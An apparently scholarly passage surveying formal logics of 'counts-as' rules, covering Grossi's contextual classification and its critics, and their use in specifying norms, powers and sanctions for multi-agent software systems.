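One can reply by writing the exception into the first rule, so that it reads "if the official pronounces the words and nobody is threatening him, the couple is married". This restores a sensible context. However, someone who knows only that the official pronounced the words can no longer conclude that the couple is married, because they would also need to know that nobody was threatening him. Each newly discovered exception also requires rewriting the rule.

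Governatori and Rotolo illustrate this with a company whose rule is that an invoice is ready once somebody has checked it. The finance department may delegate the job to the shipping department, but it must prepare invoices for special orders itself. If a shipping clerk signs the invoice for an ordinary order, the goods can leave, but the same signature does not make a special order's invoice ready. The company can add this exception as a separate rule with higher priority, without changing the general rule.

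Their system can also compute all its conclusions in time linear in the size of the rule set, whereas satisfiability for proper contextual classification is NP-complete. This comparison somewhat overstates their system's advantage, since its rules use a much simpler language.

Grossi's definitions work well for a finished rulebook that lists its exceptions, but the objection seems right about law as people actually apply it, with exceptions that nobody has yet thought of. Accepting the objection need not mean abandoning classification, since Grossi and Jones interpret the logic of Gelati and his colleagues as contextual classification "modulo exceptions".

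### One context or two?

Grossi's formula evaluates both A and B in one context. In *Count-As Conditionals, Classification and Context* (2006), Boella and van der Torre propose two contexts, so that the statement becomes "X in context C₀ is classified as Y in context C". Grossi's version is the special case in which the two contexts are the same. Boella and van der Torre argue that the general version covers more examples and has a weaker logic.

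In *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre consider a society in which a fenced field counts as the property of the person who fenced it. The fence belongs to the everyday description of the world, and property to the legal one. They hold that a brute fact cannot also be a legal category, so they reject "A counts as A". With two contexts, we can let C₀ be the everyday description and C the legal one.

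Chaining then becomes harder because the first step ends with a legal fact in C, but a second step of the same form starts from a fact in C₀. We need a further rule to connect them. We can also easily describe the racing driver as a driver in C₀ who is not a driver in C.

Grossi could achieve much of this with one context by using different atoms for ordinary and legal terms. That requires extra vocabulary, and the modeller has to remember which terms are which. Two contexts show the difference in the notation, so the proposal is probably better seen as a convenient generalisation of Grossi's analysis than as a refutation of it.

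### Do the members have to accept the rules?

Grossi takes contexts as given. In *The logic of acceptance*, Lorini, Longin, Gaudou and colleagues (2009) want to explain how institutions can exist and change without an outside designer. Their basic formula means that a group of agents, acting as members of an institution, accepts some sentence. A counts as B in the institution when every group of its members accepts A → B and at least one group in some institution does not accept it.

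The definition has the same form as proper contextual classification and yields the same laws, but it replaces truth throughout the context with acceptance by all groups.

The argument for this approach is that a rule hardly exists if nobody accepts it. But the definition is very demanding. It treats a single member as a group, so if one park keeper, acting as a park keeper, refuses to accept that bicycles are vehicles, the counts-as statement is false, whereas legal rules usually remain in force despite such dissent.

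Grossi's logic does not explain why any set of rules is in force, and Grossi and his co-authors can leave that question to others. His theory is compatible with that of Lorini and his colleagues. Grossi and Jones report that Lorini's group added axioms to their own logic and embedded the logic of proper contextual classification in the result.

### The hand goes down but the bid remains

Sileno and colleagues accept that "bicycles count as vehicles" is a classification, but they object to reading rules such as "raising a hand counts as making a bid" the same way. The bid remains after the bidder lowers the hand. A classification relates its two terms within a single situation, so once the hand is down, the rule read as a classification no longer implies that there is a bid.

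They therefore use Petri nets, diagrams in which events move tokens between places. Raising a hand during an auction triggers the event of making a bid, which leaves a token for the bid that stays until another event removes it. For bicycles they use an ordinary conditional, because the legal status lasts exactly as long as the thing is a bicycle.

Grossi could describe the past in the antecedent, for example "someone has raised a hand, and nobody has made a higher bid since". This classifies the later situation correctly, but the modeller has to work out in advance everything that could end the bid and write it into the rule, which a theory of change should do instead. The objection therefore succeeds for rules about acts, but not for rules about what things are.

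Grossi and Jones list the relation between counts-as and action first among their open problems. They note that Jones and Sergot had stressed this relation from the start, as part of a theory of institutional power, but that later work had not addressed it systematically.

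## How can counts-as rules specify what artificial agents may do?

To keep bicycles out of the park, the town needs a ban on vehicles as well as a rule that classifies bicycles as vehicles. A designer writing a complete rulebook for software agents would prefer to state bans and definitions in the same logic. In the 1950s the American logician Alan Ross Anderson showed how to express obligations, including bans, without a special operator for "it is obligatory that". Let V stand for "there is a violation". Then φ is obligatory if, necessarily, V is true whenever φ is false.

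Anderson's necessity was not relative to any institution. The context operator that Grossi and colleagues used in 2005 supplies what is missing. φ is obligatory in context *c* if its absence counts as a violation there:

[*c*](¬φ → V).

An act is forbidden if performing it counts as a violation, and permitted if some situation in the context includes the act without a violation. Obligations are then classifications that hold within a context, so we can chain them with other classifications, such as the rule that bicycles count as vehicles.

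Obligations defined by this reduction also inherit the oddities of contextual classification. Suppose someone ought to post a letter. Neither posting nor burning it means failing to post it, which is a violation, so by the reduction the person also ought to post it or burn it. Alf Ross raised this puzzle in 1941. It is another form of the Nixon sentence and causes little trouble, because anyone who burns the letter without posting it still commits a violation.

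Rules for people who have already broken a rule are harder to represent. King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, gives the example of a ban on fences combined with a rule that any fence should be white. With a single violation constant V, every fence is already a violation, so the second rule adds nothing and a white fence is no better than a green one. Using separate constants for having a fence and for having one of the wrong colour solves this. A green fence then produces both violations, and a white fence produces only the first.

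Grossi (2011), in *Norms as ascriptions of violations*, returned to the reduction with a new definition of counts-as and applied it to two standard problems of deontic logic, Chisholm's paradox (a relative of the fence case) and Jørgensen's dilemma. The dilemma is that people seem to draw inferences from commands all the time, although logic deals with truth and commands are neither true nor false. The reduction turns a ban into a statement that can be true or false, such as "a vehicle in the park is a violation".

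However, V is just another atomic sentence. Nothing in the logic makes a violation bad or gives an agent a reason to avoid it, so a system designer still has to decide what happens when V is true.

### A web service that must not discriminate

Rules for software agents mostly concern actions, so Grossi, Dignum and Meyer (2007) turned to description logic, a logic of concepts and their inclusions, in *A Formal Road from Institutional Norms to Organizational Structures*. Their concepts are types of states a system can be in and types of steps between states. The formula A ⊑ B means that every A is a B, and ∀A.B describes the states from which every step of type A ends in a state of type B.

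An institution is then a list of inclusions in two vocabularies. The brute vocabulary describes what the system does, such as sending a numbered message, and the institutional vocabulary has terms such as "accept" and "violation". Bridge axioms connect the two, normally with a brute term on the left and an institutional term on the right. They are counts-as statements, such as "ticking a certain box on a form counts as agreeing to the use of one's data for research". All the other rules use only institutional terms.

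Grossi and colleagues illustrate this with an institution that regulates access to public web services and forbids discrimination by citizenship. A programmer cannot implement that ban directly, because no instruction in the code corresponds to "discriminate". The specification has to define discrimination in terms of messages.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Discriminating always leads to a violation | ⊤ ⊑ ∀DISCR.viol |
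| If the requester is Dutch, discriminating leads to acceptance | dutch ⊑ ∀DISCR.accepted |
| If the requester is not Dutch, discriminating leads to non-acceptance | ¬dutch ⊑ ∀DISCR.¬accepted |
| Accepting the requester if Dutch and otherwise rejecting counts as discriminating | if dutch then ACCEPT else REJECT ⊑ DISCR |
| Sending message 33 counts as accepting | SEND33 ⊑ ACCEPT |
| Sending message 38 counts as rejecting | SEND38 ⊑ REJECT |

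The symbol ⊤ covers all states, so the first line is Anderson's reduction applied to an action. If a service sends message 33 to Dutch requesters and message 38 to others, the rules classify it as discriminating. Sending message 33 counts as accepting. Accepting a Dutch requester is the first branch of the procedure in the fourth line, so it counts as discriminating, and by the first line a violation follows. For a requester who is not Dutch, the same reasoning applies to message 38 and the second branch. The rules therefore turn the ban on discrimination into a ban on a procedure that a programmer can recognise.

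Unfortunately, under the fourth line, even a service that accepts everyone commits a violation whenever it accepts a Dutch requester. In this logic, a step belongs to an if-then-else type if it fits one of the branches, and accepting a Dutch requester fits the first branch no matter how the service treats anyone else. The only decisions that avoid violations are therefore rejecting Dutch requesters and accepting all others.

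The formula is mistaken because it classifies single steps, while discrimination is a pattern across cases. A designer could require the step to begin with a check of the requester's citizenship, so that a service that never checks would at least not count as discriminating. Grossi and his co-authors include only enough detail to demonstrate the method, so the mistake does not count against bridge axioms as such. It still shows that a specification can be wrong even when each line sounds right to its designer.

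### Why paying ten euros is not discrimination

A designer can keep the institutional rules and replace only the bridge axioms, as two towns can share a ban on vehicles but disagree about whether bicycles count as vehicles. But not every replacement makes sense. Suppose the designer writes that a requester's payment of ten euros counts as discrimination by the service. Every such payment is then a step of type DISCR, so it must have the effects that the second and third lines of the table give to discrimination. Requesters who pay ten euros are therefore accepted if and only if they are Dutch.

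Grossi and colleagues conclude that the translation is unacceptable because paying doesn't have the effects of discriminating. The translation that uses messages 33 and 38 passes the same test, given the further rules that accepting leads to acceptance and rejecting to non-acceptance.

The bad translation has strange but consistent consequences, so the logic alone does not rule it out, and a person has to notice that something is wrong. A formal conflict appears only when the specification includes more about payments. Suppose we add that paying ten euros gets any requester accepted. A payment by a requester who is not Dutch would then have to end in a state where this person both is and is not accepted. No such state exists, so only Dutch requesters can pay. If we also add that every requester can pay at any time, it follows that every requester is Dutch. How many mistakes the logic can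 detect therefore depends on how much background knowledge the designer has written down.

### Being entitled to bid and being able to bid

Bridge axioms can also give agents powers. In the paper's auction, two rules let a buyer make a bid. One is that sending message 49 counts as bidding. The other is that if agent *i* has the role of buyer and agent *j* that of seller, *i*'s bidding leads to a state in which *i*'s bid stands. Agents also acquire and lose roles through counts-as rules. Sending the required data, such as a valid credit card number, and receiving a notification from the system together count as taking on a role, and sending message 9 counts as giving it up.

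This notation handles the case of the bride's uncle better than the three definitions of counts-as do. It labels every action with the agent who performs it, and an agent's power to bid depends on its role. If an outsider forces a buyer to send message 49, the result is a bid by the buyer, and no rule makes it a bid by the outsider. The rules are also templates that apply to every agent, so a rule for priests would cover Father Murphy without naming him. The notation still cannot express that the outsider caused the message.

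A power is of no use to an agent who cannot perform the required act. Grossi and colleagues compare a buyer who cannot send message 49 with a priest who cannot speak the words of the ceremony. Both are entitled to do something they cannot do. The institution's rules determine only what agents are entitled to do. A second list of formulas, the infrastructure, specifies the states in which an agent can carry out each brute action. For example, if a service can send message 33 in every state, it follows that it can accept a requester in every state.

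The designer can also use infrastructure to prevent violations, an approach called regimentation in the literature on multi-agent systems. In the auction, a winning buyer who does not pay commits a violation. Buyers can pay by bank transfer or credit card, and the designer can build the system so that a winning buyer can take only those two actions. The rulebook still includes the obligation to pay, but buyers cannot violate it.

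The paper derives a chart of the organisation from the rules and the infrastructure. The chart's links show what each role can do and ought to do towards another. Buyers, for instance, get an "ought to pay" link to sellers. The derivation doesn't work in reverse, because the chart omits the bridge axioms. Someone who has only the chart can see that buyers can bid, but not which message counts as a bid.

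### What a computer can decide

All these inferences are easy to follow by hand, but a designer with hundreds of rules would want a program to make them. For the full language, which can describe actions, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a description, such as "an accepted requester in a state without violations", is possible under a given specification. Grossi and colleagues trace this undecidability to the inclusions between types of steps, such as the rule that message 33 counts as accepting. The logic of proper contextual classification avoids the problem because it describes situations rather than steps.

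The paper suggests translating specifications approximately into a weaker language, for which an algorithm can answer such questions in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. This language still allows rules by which a sequence of steps counts as another step, so it can express the rules for taking on and giving up a role. It can also express that a certain kind of step can, or cannot, lead to a violation. But it has no negation, no "or" and no "after every step of this type". The paper's main example, the procedure that treats Dutch requesters differently from others, needs negation and "or", so it cannot be fully expressed in this language.

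The paper supports its method with definitions and worked specifications. It contains no test on a running system.

### Fines and locked gates

*Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics* (2008), by Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, came closer to a working system by introducing a small programming language. The language's counts-as rules derive institutional facts from brute facts, and its sanction rules do the reverse.

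Dastani and colleagues give the example of a railway station. Being on the platform without a ticket counts as a violation, and a sanction rule imposes a ten-euro fine for it. Being on a train without a ticket counts as a special violation that the language never allows to occur, so a passenger's attempt to board without one fails, as if there were a locked gate. The designer can thus choose for each rule whether to punish violations or prevent them. Dastani and colleagues prefer to have both options because prevention reduces the agents' autonomy, and they criticise an earlier platform, AMELI, for offering only prevention.

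The paper also gives a sound and complete logic for such programs and uses it to prove that no passenger in the example can enter and then board without a ticket. The authors had an interpreter for programs without norms and were still building one for programs with norms.

The program recomputes the institutional facts after every action. If the passenger on the platform buys a ticket, the violation disappears, but the fine remains because it is now a brute fact. This suits tickets but is awkward for auctions, where the objection of Sileno and his colleagues applies again because the bid disappears when the bidder's hand goes down. Although a bid isn't a punishment, a programmer could use a "sanction" rule to record it as a brute fact.

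### Rules about making rules

Legislators have to follow rules too. King discusses the European Union's Data Retention Directive, which required member states to ensure that communications metadata, such as the time of a phone call, was stored for 6 to 24 months. The European Court of Justice found that the directive violated the Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In King's reconstruction, storing metadata counts as storing personal data, and storing personal data without consent counts as processing data unfairly. An obligation to store metadata without consent is therefore an obligation to process data unfairly, which conflicts with the charter's requirement of fair processing.

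The counts-as rules here translate concrete terms into abstract ones, as bridge axioms do. King traces the reduction of norms to counts-as rules from Anderson to Grossi, but does not use it for obligations. With a separate operator for obligation, it is simple to express the charter's requirement that no one may be obliged to store a user's metadata without the user's consent. If every norm is a counts-as rule, the charter needs a rule about another rule, roughly that "storing metadata counts as compliance" counts as a violation in certain contexts. King finds this far more complex than the version with an operator.

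Grossi's logic can express such a rule because it allows one context operator inside another, so complexity alone is not a decisive objection. A bigger difficulty is that contexts are fixed within a model. A legislator who wants to know which of two bills would violate the charter therefore has to build two models and compare them from outside, whereas King wants to formalise the comparison itself.

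King wrote a program to check compliance automatically and ran it on the data retention case. *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?*, by King, Virginia Dignum and Jonker, then dealt with amendments. In their system, an event such as a majority vote can count as changing a rule, and the institution moves to a new version with its own record of past and future states. If a tax rule comes into force on Monday and the tax year starts on Tuesday, then on Tuesday there is an obligation to pay tax in the new version but not in the old one.

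Keeping both versions of the rules makes it possible to limit retroactive laws. In one of the paper's examples, a government's rule change counts as legal only if everyone who is a past criminal under the new version was already one under the old version. Checking this condition requires comparing the same moment under both versions.

In King and colleagues' account, institutional facts also persist until some event ends them, so a bid can still stand after the bidder lowers their hand. This requires a more elaborate theory, in which counts-as rules trigger events and change states rather than simply classify a situation.

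Situated artificial institutions, which de Brito, Hübner and Boissier described in 2019, likewise separate norms from constitutive rules. The constitutive rules determine which institutional statuses exist, given the facts in the agents' environment, and the norms refer to those statuses. The approach does not prescribe a theory of norms, so a designer could replace one account of obligation with another without changing the constitutive rules. This is impossible if each obligation is itself a counts-as rule.

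No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply Grossi's analysis to current AI agents. Recent papers that use counts-as rules for agents draw on other sources. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) credits Searle, and *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (2026) relies on Boella and van der Torre.
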